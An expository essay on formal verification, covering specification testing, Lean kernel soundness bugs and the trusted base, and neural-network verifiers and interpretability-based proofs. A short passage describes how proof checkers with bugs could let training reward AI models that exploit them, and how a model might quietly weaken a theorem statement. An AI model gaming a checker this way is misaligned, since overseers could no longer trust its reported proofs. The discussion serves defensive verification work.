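Anyone can write this down without knowing whether N exists, since one can generally translate a sentence without knowing whether it is true. If N does not exist, the statement is false and Lean will not accept a proof of it. The textbook arguably assumes that N exists without asserting it, but making that assumption explicit helps anyone who wants to check the textbook.

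A translator can also leave difficult cases unanswered, just as a verifier can reject a program it cannot prove correct. Bastounis and colleagues' theorem applies only to a translator that must settle every case. It sets no limit on translating "return the first position of k, or −1 if k is absent", where the answer obviously exists.

They rightly warn that a loop that stops when Lean accepts the result does not check what the result means. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations differs from the accompanying paper. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five. They conclude that the Lean proof establishes the theorem but does not validate the paper's argument. This matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the argument, but people who use a verified program depend on the theorem, so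 a different proof of it does them no harm.

Ambiguity is a more common difficulty. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that a sentence can have more than one faithful translation. "Remove the duplicates from [1,2,2]" could mean returning [1,2] or [1]. More computing power cannot establish which one the user wanted, but a tool can find an input on which the two readings differ and prompt the user to choose.

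### Ways to test a specification

Anyone can test a specification by checking whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A specification for sorting should accept [1,2,3] as the result for [3,1,2], and reject [], [0,0,0] and [1,2,2]. The wrong answers are especially useful, because a specification that is too weak will still accept every right one. *The Specification Spectrum* recommends testing general properties of a program on random inputs, but its example for sorting checks only that the output is in order. Trying the empty list as a wrong answer would reveal that the example doesn't check whether the output has the same elements as the input.

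Some checks need no examples. A solver can look for an input that satisfies the precondition, and if it proves there is none, any proof about the program is vacuous. This would have exposed the impossible hypothesis 3^x = 5. A solver can also check whether the postcondition is true of every possible result. Neither check can detect a specification that is merely incomplete, such as the one that accepted [9] as a list from the collection.

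Another method, mutation, makes small changes to the program and tries to verify it again. If the verifier still accepts the program, either the change was harmless or the specification does not cover what changed. For example, if insertion sort still verifies after `>` is replaced with `>=`, the specification does not cover the order of equal items. A rejection is harder to interpret, because the changed program may be correct but need different loop invariants.

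People can also review a specification, but they do not always agree. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three reviewers scored the translation about matrices and their inverses 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Pairs of reviewers agreed only 70 to 75 percent of the time on whether the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected were faithful. People also wrote CLEVER's faulty references. Sosso and colleagues note that earlier automated tests had flagged 18 of the benchmark's 161 problems. Their agents, which had to support each objection with an argument or a counterexample, found faults in 80. It therefore seems worthwhile to have an agent look for counterexamples before a person approves the specification.

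An existing program can also serve as a reference, as CPython did for the Python interpreter verified with Verus. Tolmach and Klaus recommend testing any executable model against the original program on random inputs. They prefer a fixed translation tool to a language model because correcting one of the tool's rules corrects every translation that uses it.

*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a messy real-world application may be longer and harder to write than the application itself. This is not true of sorting. For a larger application, developers can specify the properties that matter most, such as the rule that every accepted transaction can pay its fee, and test the rest.

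## What has to be trusted once a proof is accepted

Suppose Lean has accepted a proof that the recursive function `isort` sorts every list, and the specification is the right one. Anyone who runs the program must still trust that the kernel checked the proof properly, that the axioms do not contradict one another, and that the symbols in the theorem have their usual meaning. They must also trust that the compiler preserves what the function does, and that the runtime, operating system and processor all work. Computer scientists call all of this the trusted base.

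What has to be trusted depends on the kind of proof. Dafny accepts the SMT solver's result that a formula is true without checking it, so the solver is part of Dafny's trusted base, along with the code that produces the formulas. Claude's no-crash theorems for open-source libraries don't depend on a compiler, but they do depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor.

### The kernel

Developers keep kernels small so that people can examine them closely, and for years this worked. According to *Lean4Lean*, a paper about verifying a proof checker for Lean, nobody reported a soundness bug (one that lets a proof of a false statement through) in the Lean 3 kernel over its entire release history. One such bug is enough to ruin the guarantee, because anyone who can get the kernel to accept a contradiction can then prove any statement, including that an incorrect program is correct.

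On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the fault lay in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. These are data types that refer to themselves inside another type, such as a tree whose nodes each hold a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a type into a simpler one, and the conversion could drop part of the definition before the kernel had checked it. De Moura calls this a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. Nanoda did make the missing check, but it had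 an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs.

Lean's release notes credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another soundness bug, which the developers fixed three days before Kumar's disproof appeared. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a model specialised in cybersecurity to find several more mistakes in the kernel. According to Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Rocq has also had soundness bugs, a number of them in how its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of such discoveries in 2026, in Lean and other proof assistants, and attributes it to how good AI models had become at finding bugs.

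A proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger one of these bugs. Only a metaprogram, a program that builds definitions and proofs and can send them straight to the kernel, could trigger the Collatz bug. Lean's usual front end would have caught the error. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

Still, bugs in a proof checker are a concern for people who train models on its verdicts. A training run that rewards every accepted proof would also reward one that exploits a bug. Longer searches add to the risk, because each extra attempt is another chance to find the bug.

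### Axioms and definitions

Most Lean proofs use no more than three axioms. One makes equivalent statements equal, another lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, and the third is a version of the axiom of choice. There is good reason to think these axioms are consistent. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore produce one in the set theory.

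The greater risk is that somebody adds a bad axiom. A Lean file can declare any statement to be an axiom, and `sorry`, the stand-in for a missing proof, works much the same way. According to DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, some verifiers of the 1980s relied on axioms for sets that contradicted each other or were false if an empty set existed.

Definitions can mislead a reader even when the kernel and the axioms are fine. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line file that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is true under the new definition because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean's official tools accepted the file and displayed the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. A file about sorting could similarly redefine ≤ to hold between any two numbers, and every list would then count as sorted.

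### The compiler and runtime

lean-zip, the compression library with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original, has undergone an unusually direct test of what lies outside its proofs. The experiment on kirancodes.me began by removing the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent looking for bugs wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs they found no memory errors in the Lean code and two bugs outside the proofs.

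One was in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes of memory, and computed that sum with 64-bit numbers that wrap around at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime would reserve 23 bytes and try to read far more data into them. This is the same kind of overflow that broke Java's binary search, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

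The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which no theorems cover. That code used the size given in the archive's header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The impressive absence of memory errors owes little to the theorem about decompression, since the unverified archive code had none either. Programs written in Lean are largely safe from such errors because ordinary Lean code can't write outside an array. The theorem adds a guarantee that the decompressed data is correct, but the fuzzers mostly tested for crashes.

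Earlier studies also found bugs outside the verified code. Random testing of C compilers in 2011 found bugs in the unverified front end of CompCert, the compiler proved correct in Coq, but none in its verified optimisation passes. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems (programs that run across several computers). They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most of the 16 arose where verified code met unverified code, because the proofs relied on false assumptions about the network or the file system.

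A fault in low-level code can also make a false theorem look proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its usual check marks beside a few lines that do not prove the theorem. The security company used GPT-5.6 to find the flaw, which was in a function that extracts substrings; the kernel's logic was sound.

### The operating system and processor

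Operating systems sometimes lose data. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux kernel* (2026), a digest of changes to Linux, lists a September 2026 fix for a bug in the handling of large blocks of memory. Linux could lose the mark recording that a program had changed a block, and then discard the changes without reporting an error. The bug affected programs that hand back unused memory in a particular way. A verified sorting program that did so could have executed every instruction correctly and still lost part of its array.

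The best-known processor failure is the division bug in Intel's Pentium, discovered in 1994. The chip was missing entries from a table it used for division, so it computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. No proof about a program's source code would have revealed this. Other faults are harder to diagnose. On the podcast Oxide and Friends, engineers from the computer company Oxide describe tracing corrupted data in a simple network transfer to a bug involving speculation, in which a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether it will need them.

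A proof about machine code also depends on a correct formal model of the processor. Researchers who verified xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, found 11 bugs in its code and one in the formal model of RISC-V that their proofs relied on.

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded with a guide to what such code establishes, Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions to ask, especially if AI wrote the code:

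1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the axioms it should?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

A wrong formal statement can look right. Buzzard gives the example that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. A mismatch that leaves the statement true is more dangerous, because a proof can still compile. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI never said that it did.

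Some statements also take a lot of reading. Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He considers the proof's existence to be by far the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the classification false. Proofs about programs don't always offer that reassurance, because a definition that is too weak, such as a definition of "in order", can make the proof easier.

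Compiling a proof can also be a serious obstacle. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, his computer soon ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He also recommends running such code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in principle delete the user's files.

The third question is the easiest, because Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, though the list needs some interpretation. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on its own site. With the newest version of Lean, the axiom of choice newly appeared in the lists for eight theorems. In the example the site explains, the file and the meaning of the theorem had not changed, but Lean had found a different proof of a routine fact. Two other files no longer compiled,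 and thirteen descriptions on the site overstated what the theorems proved. All 26 files passed six kernels, so a reader who had asked only the fourth question would have found nothing wrong.

A tool called comparator automates part of this. The user writes a file with the theorem to be proved and a list of permitted axioms, and the tool checks that a submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem from those axioms. A model therefore can't quietly weaken the statement. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, shows why one defence isn't enough, with seven tiny files that all compile:

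| File | Number | What exposes the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Reading the statement and its definitions |
| An added axiom or a missing proof | 2 | Listing the axioms |
| A proof that bypasses the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel again on the compiled file |
| Honest proof that 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 | No problem |

### Is a second checker worth having?

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of independent checking. It requires a proof assistant to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory. When the Collatz disproof appeared, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The independent checker nanoda also missed the error behind that disproof.

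De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, contained some evidence on the other side, since nanoda caught all the kernel mistakes Selsam had found. But Lean's release notes describe a later bug where nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. Lean's developers believe that another checker, lean4lean, does not have that bug. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure on Collatz to blind spots the two checkers shared. According to De Moura, however, the bugs were unrelated.

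Using two proof checkers with unrelated bugs gives good protection against accidents, since an honest mistake would have to trigger a bug in both. It gives less protection against an attacker, who can look for a bug in each checker and write a proof that exploits both. Anyone checking proofs from an untrusted source therefore needs the current version of every checker.

Paulson would rather make kernels smaller. Lean and Rocq build nested types and recursive functions into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug and many of Rocq's bugs arose. In Isabelle and HOL Light, developers construct these features outside the kernel from a few basic axioms. Paulson admits that this is laborious, but a mistake in the construction can't lead to a contradiction.

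Another approach is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and verified under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The correctness theorem states that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction. The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

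Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so con-leche could be unsound only if the kernel accepted a wrong proof of that particular theorem. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime, which con-leche needs to run, is a more realistic worry. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from bugs in either runtime.

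Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Lean's mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Mathematicians used it to check a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. But one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of passing proofs to outside checkers can't handle developments that large.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to the whole project of program verification in their 1979 paper, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a proof's logic alone doesn't make people believe a theorem. Mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it, generalise it and use its ideas elsewhere, and they come to trust the theorem if it survives this. The three thought that proofs about programs could never earn belief this way, because they are long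 and dull and nobody would read them for pleasure or explain them to a colleague.

DeMillo and Lipton repeated the argument in November 2026, against OpenAI's papers. They argue that when a machine has checked a proof that no person can read, people learn only whether it was verified. They also warn that one undetected flaw in a shared library could spread to everything built on it.

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979) was right that people wouldn't read the proofs. At ten lines a minute, reading one of Claude's no-crash proofs, which is about 600,000 lines long, would take 1,000 hours. In some ways the situation is now worse for verification than the paper predicted, because many machine-written proofs have no human reader at all. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, ran to about 500,000 lines and took about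 20 work-years, but people wrote those lines, so each had at least one human reader.

Having people read proofs is a poor safeguard for programs. Jon Bentley's textbook proof of binary search went through the process of reading and discussion that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis recommended, yet an integer overflow bug in the program survived for decades. A proof checker that models machine integers would have rejected the proof.

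A proof checker's yes-or-no result is more useful to someone who uses a program than to a mathematician looking for ideas. Someone who sorts a list of exam marks wants the list in order and will never read the proof. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems that Lean has verified but regards this as an appeal to authority, since a mathematician knows a result only after studying it. Software users have always relied on some kind of authority, and a proof checker is a better authority than most.

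Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that people do not fully understand code written by AI agents, so they need some other assurance. If nobody has read the program, rejecting a proof because it is also unread leaves only tests to rely on.

The warning about shared libraries is more serious, though how serious depends on the kind of flaw. A false theorem can enter a library only through a bad axiom, which the axiom list shows, or through a bug in the checker. After fixing such a bug, developers can recheck every old proof by machine, which no community of readers could do. But a wrong definition passes every recheck, and every theorem that uses it inherits the mistake. Definitions, specifications and checkers therefore still need the social process that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis described. These are much shorter than the proofs but can still be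 long. The proofs about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of them.

### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in a 1988 paper, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. One can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. People can learn only from experience whether an electrical circuit will behave as its description requires, and experience never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that the idea of proving what a running program will do comes from confusing the algorithm with the physical process.

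Many computer scientists were angry, and several replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They said they prove a program correct relative to a model of the machine, much as an engineer uses assumed properties of steel to calculate the load a bridge can carry. They accepted Fetzer's point about certainty but denied that it makes proofs useless.

Verification can also extend closer to the hardware, leaving less software to be trusted. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) describes such a proof for Milawa, a theorem prover with a kernel of about 2,000 lines. The proof covers the kernel, the logic and the underlying Lisp system, which comes to about 7,000 machine instructions. It ends at a mathematical model of an x86 processor. As Fetzer would say, any such proof has to end at some model, however far down it goes.

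The length of a proof doesn't affect this objection. A theorem with a 600,000-line proof and one with a ten-line proof can rest on the same model of the processor, and neither guarantee holds if the chip doesn't match it. The longer proof does rule out errors in the program's own logic. The remaining assumptions are about hardware that millions of other programs use, so evidence about it accumulates much faster than evidence about any one program, though it can still arrive late, as it did with the Pentium.

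Fetzer's argument also applies to the checker, because a proof checker is a program on a physical machine. Lean's acceptance of 13 million lines is strong evidence that a valid proof exists, but a memory fault during the run could in principle have produced the same result. The strictest mode of Lean's rechecking command includes a version of the kernel that is meant to stop if its memory becomes corrupted. Running different checkers on different computers also reduces the risk, because the same fault would have to occur in each.

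## Programs stored in network weights

Every proof so far has been about a program text, even when that text was machine code. A procedure stored only in a network's weights has no loops to attach invariants to, but a proof for a very small network still takes only a few lines.

### A network that finds the larger number

Many networks consist mainly of ReLU units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero. One unit is enough to find the larger of two numbers:

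```
ReLU(a − b) + b = max(a, b)
```

The formula ReLU(a − b) + b gives the larger of a and b. If a ≥ b, ReLU leaves a − b unchanged and the output is a. If a < b, ReLU replaces a − b with 0 and the output is b. Similarly, a − ReLU(a − b) gives the smaller number. The two formulas together make a compare-and-swap, so a neural network with the right weights can reproduce any sorting network, and one can prove that it sorts.

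Training rarely produces such tidy weights. Suppose it leaves a weight of 0.99 on a − b:

```
0.99 × ReLU(a − b) + b
```

For the input (1, 0), this gives 0.99. A compare-and-swap with this weight would turn the pair into 0.01 and 0.99. These values are in order, but neither is one of the original items, so the network does not sort.

A weaker statement is still provable. If a < b, the output is exactly b. Otherwise it is 0.99a + 0.01b, which falls short of a by 0.01 × (a − b). For inputs between 0 and 1, the error is therefore at most 0.01. Errors can add up when one compare-and-swap feeds another, so after ten layers the same argument proves only that each output is within 0.1 of the right value.

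Rounding can remove the error. If the inputs are exam marks from 0 to 40, the error is at most 0.4, so rounding to the nearest whole number gives the exact answer. Rounding after every layer also stops the errors from adding up. With marks up to 100, rounding fails because the pair (100, 0) gives 99.

Even the ideal weights give exact results only in real-number arithmetic. Networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are 2^−24 apart just above 0.5. If a is 0.5 + 2^−24 and b is 2^−25, the computer rounds a − b to 0.5, then rounds 0.5 + b to 0.5 again, so it returns 0.5, slightly less than the correct answer, a. The two-case proof is valid, but it assumes exact arithmetic, as did the proofs of binary search that ignored overflow.

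### How a verifier handles a larger network

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, in which a network verifier tries to show that no input in an allowed set leads to an output in an unacceptable set. For the max network, suppose that a and b lie between 0 and 1 and that any output above 1 is unacceptable.

The quickest method tracks the range of each quantity. Here a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. Adding b gives an output range of 0 to 2. This range is valid but too wide, because it allows ReLU(a − b) and b both to be 1, when ReLU(a − b) can be 1 only if b is 0.

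A better method, linear bound propagation, tracks how quantities depend on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (a − b + 1)/2 + b = (a + b + 1)/2, which cannot exceed 1.5. The −b/2 term cancels half of b, but the bound is still above 1.

Splitting the problem into the cases a ≥ b and a < b proves that the output lies between 0 and 1, because it is exactly a in the first case and exactly b in the second. The leading verifiers use a method called branch and bound, which computes bounds and splits a case in two only where the bounds are too loose.

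If each of k units has two cases, there can be 2^k combinations of cases, though many may be impossible. A network that sorts three different numbers with three compare-and-swaps has eight combinations, but only six can occur, one for each starting order. A verifier has to determine which combinations can occur, and 300 units allow about 2 × 10^90 of them.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver that delays splitting. According to *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), it temporarily ignores the ReLU constraints and solves only the linear part of the problem. For the max network, it might begin with b = 1 and a ReLU output of 1, which add up to the forbidden output 2. But a is at most 1, so a − b is not positive and the ReLU output should be 0. The solver then tries to repair such mismatches. It may have to split on some units, but *Conv-Reluplex*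 (2026) notes that this is often unnecessary. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier tools could.

No known method is fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. One can see why by turning a logic puzzle into a network. Let each input stand for a statement, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x or y or not z" becomes:

```
1 − ReLU(z − x − y)
```

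The clause "x or y or not z" is 0 if x and y are false and z is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding up the clauses shows whether all of them hold. The inputs could also be fractions, but a second output can detect these because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that always answered quickly could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind, known as 3-SAT, quickly, and most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do that.

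This limit applies to the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a set of 100 such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester converted into networks. Three verifiers solved all of them.

### How large a network can be

The annual VNN-COMP contest is the best measure of what these tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds without splitting proved only 544, though it also ran on a machine without a graphics processor.

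The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as these results for α,β-CROWN show:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller (2026) | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance (2026) | 13,000 each | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers (2025) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| TinyImageNet classifier (2025) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
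| VGG16 image classifier (2025) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled every problem about a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of those about networks a thousand times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change. If a unit's input keeps the same sign throughout the allowed range, the verifier doesn't need to split on that unit, and small changes leave many units in this state. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the easiest ones.

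How a network represents its function also affects how hard it is to verify. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but more of its units can change sign, which makes the same property harder to prove. Similarly, of the two versions of insertion sort, the one that copies items instead of swapping them needs a more complicated invariant.

Progress has been fast on some problems. The 45 ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLU units each. In 2017, verifying their properties took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each.

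### Can one trust the verifier?

A counterexample from a network verifier is easy to check by running the network on it. When the verifier finds no counterexample exists, it usually doesn't produce a proof that another program could check, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the whole verifier.

One test in the 2025 contest consisted of 50 false properties with counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT and CORA reported 12 and 18 of the properties, respectively, as proved, and the contest's scoring gave them points for these results.

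The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, and the contest recorded no wrong answers from it. That record is a much weaker reason for trust than we have with AI-written Dafny or Lean proofs, where a separate program checks every proof. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the contest.

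Floating-point arithmetic also causes problems. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another. Until then, they had accepted counterexamples within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another correctly "refuted" it. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, so a proved property can still fail very close to a boundary when the network runs.

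### Why "recognises a pedestrian" has no specification

Most of the contest's properties concern stability, also called local robustness. The precondition allows all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small ε in each colour value, and the postcondition requires the network to give each of them the same label as the photograph. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step out of 255.

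This is a much weaker claim than "the network recognises pedestrians". Proving that would require defining which images show a pedestrian as a condition on pixel values. Nobody knows how to do this, which is why people train networks for the task. A person can label one photograph, and a proof can extend that label to nearly identical images, but a photograph of another street falls outside the precondition.

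Stability by itself is also easy to achieve. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" never changes its output, just as a sorting routine that always returns an empty list never puts two items out of order. The contest's specification for an object detector requires it to keep finding the same object, with enough confidence, when the image changes slightly, but doesn't require it to find every object in the scene.

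One set of problems uses networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The researchers turned several rewordings of each sentence into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around them. The proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording could fall outside it, and many points inside may not correspond to any sentence. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems in 2026, proving 418 and refuting 662.

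Training a network to withstand larger changes to its input can also reduce its accuracy. On a standard set of small photographs, one network trained to be easy to verify classified 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 percent would still be classified correctly under any change of up to 2/255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Across six networks of this kind, 5 percent of 60,000 attempted verifications were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

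A specification can require more when the inputs have a clear meaning, as in ACAS Xu, where five numbers describe the state of the aircraft. Another set of problems includes networks that predict where a record is stored in a database. The right position is known, so the specification can limit the error for every input in a range. If the error is never more than 100 places, for example, searching the records within 100 places of the prediction is certain to find the right one. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in that set in both years.

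### Proving that a network sorts lists of any length

Sorting has a full specification, but the verifiers above work on networks with a fixed number of inputs, so a complete proof for lists of ten items would not cover lists of eleven. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021) points out that a network trained to sort may work on lists somewhat longer than those in its training data, but is not guaranteed to work on every length, or even on every list of one length.

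Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, showed how to prove correctness for one kind of network. They started from the neural programmer-interpreter, a design from *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (2015) in which a network directs a set of small programs. At each step, the network receives the name of the current program, some observations of the data, and a hidden state (a list of numbers carried over from earlier steps). It then chooses a program to call, or returns. Some of the programs are ordinary code, such as one that swaps two items. Training uses complete records of correct runs.

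One of the tasks was bubble sort, which passes through the array repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. In the original design, a single call handles a whole pass, so the hidden state builds up over more steps when the array is longer. A proof would have to consider an unlimited number of hidden states.

Cai and colleagues changed the training records so that, after each comparison, the program calls itself to deal with the rest of the pass. Each call resets the hidden state to zero, so the length of the array no longer affects what happens within a call. They trained both versions on three runs with arrays of six or seven items, then tested them on random arrays:

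| Items | Sorted correctly without recursion | With recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | 86.7% | 100% |
| 8 | 6.7% | 100% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 100% |

The right-hand column is only a test result, but recursion also makes a proof possible. In this version of bubble sort, the network's observations are the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the left item is at most the right one and whether a pointer has reached the end of the array. Only a limited number of sequences of observations can occur within one call. Let V be the set of these sequences, M the network and P an ordinary program for bubble sort. It is enough to check that

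```
for every sequence i in V,  M(i) = P(i)
```

where M(i) and P(i) are the next steps that the network and the program choose. If they agree on all of V, they agree at every step on every array, however long.

Running the network on one array of ten items was enough to cover V for bubble sort, and the array [8,2,1,2,0,8,5,8,3,7] was enough for quicksort. As with AlphaDev's short routines, so few tests can amount to a proof because only the results of comparisons affect what the program does. Addition needed 20,181 test problems because the network receives the digits themselves.

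The proof shows that the network does the same as P, an ordinary sorting program. Proving that P sorts correctly takes a separate proof of the usual kind. The check also requires already having P, which can sort without the network. Ordinary code makes the comparisons and swaps, so the network has learned only which step comes next.

The researchers worked out V partly by hand, and a missing sequence would make the proof incomplete. They had to simplify both sorting tasks to make this manageable. In their first version of bubble sort, the network received the numbers themselves, which made V much larger. An earlier version of quicksort had too many functions and observations. They acknowledge that the method would not work for inputs such as handwritten digits, where the number of cases could be infinite.

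Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built the finite set of cases into the network. At every step, the network must choose from a fixed list of states, and it handles continuous quantities separately. As with rounding in the exam-mark example, small errors disappear at each step instead of growing. The networks got perfect test scores on several algorithms, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could prove the learned algorithms correct for any test data. As before, training required the steps of the original algorithm.

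More recent work considers language models, which can be asked to sort a list without writing code. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why testing can't determine whether they always succeed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token texts, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. The paper concludes that verification needs a structured set of inputs and a finite abstraction of the model, much as Cai and colleagues needed a finite V.

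It also rejects the shortcut of limiting how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. Such limits apply to distances between lists of numbers, but an algorithm works on symbols. The limits also become looser with every layer, and they prevent the model from concentrating sharply on one item, which it must do to pick out the largest number in a list.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the weights

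If a network makes occasional mistakes, no one can prove that it is always right, but it may be possible to prove that it is right on at least a certain share of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) does this for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour.)

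The simplest proof is to run the network on every list and count the correct answers. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four, and each extra position multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works, such as that it gives the most attention to the largest number and then copies that number to the output. One can calculate from the weights how much more attention the network gives to larger numbers, and from that how many lists it must get right.

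*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The explanation works like a loop invariant. A poor explanation gives a weak bound, such as "at least 0 percent", but not a false one. The researchers found that better understanding of the network led to shorter proofs, and that the tightness of a bound was a useful measure of how faithful the explanation was.

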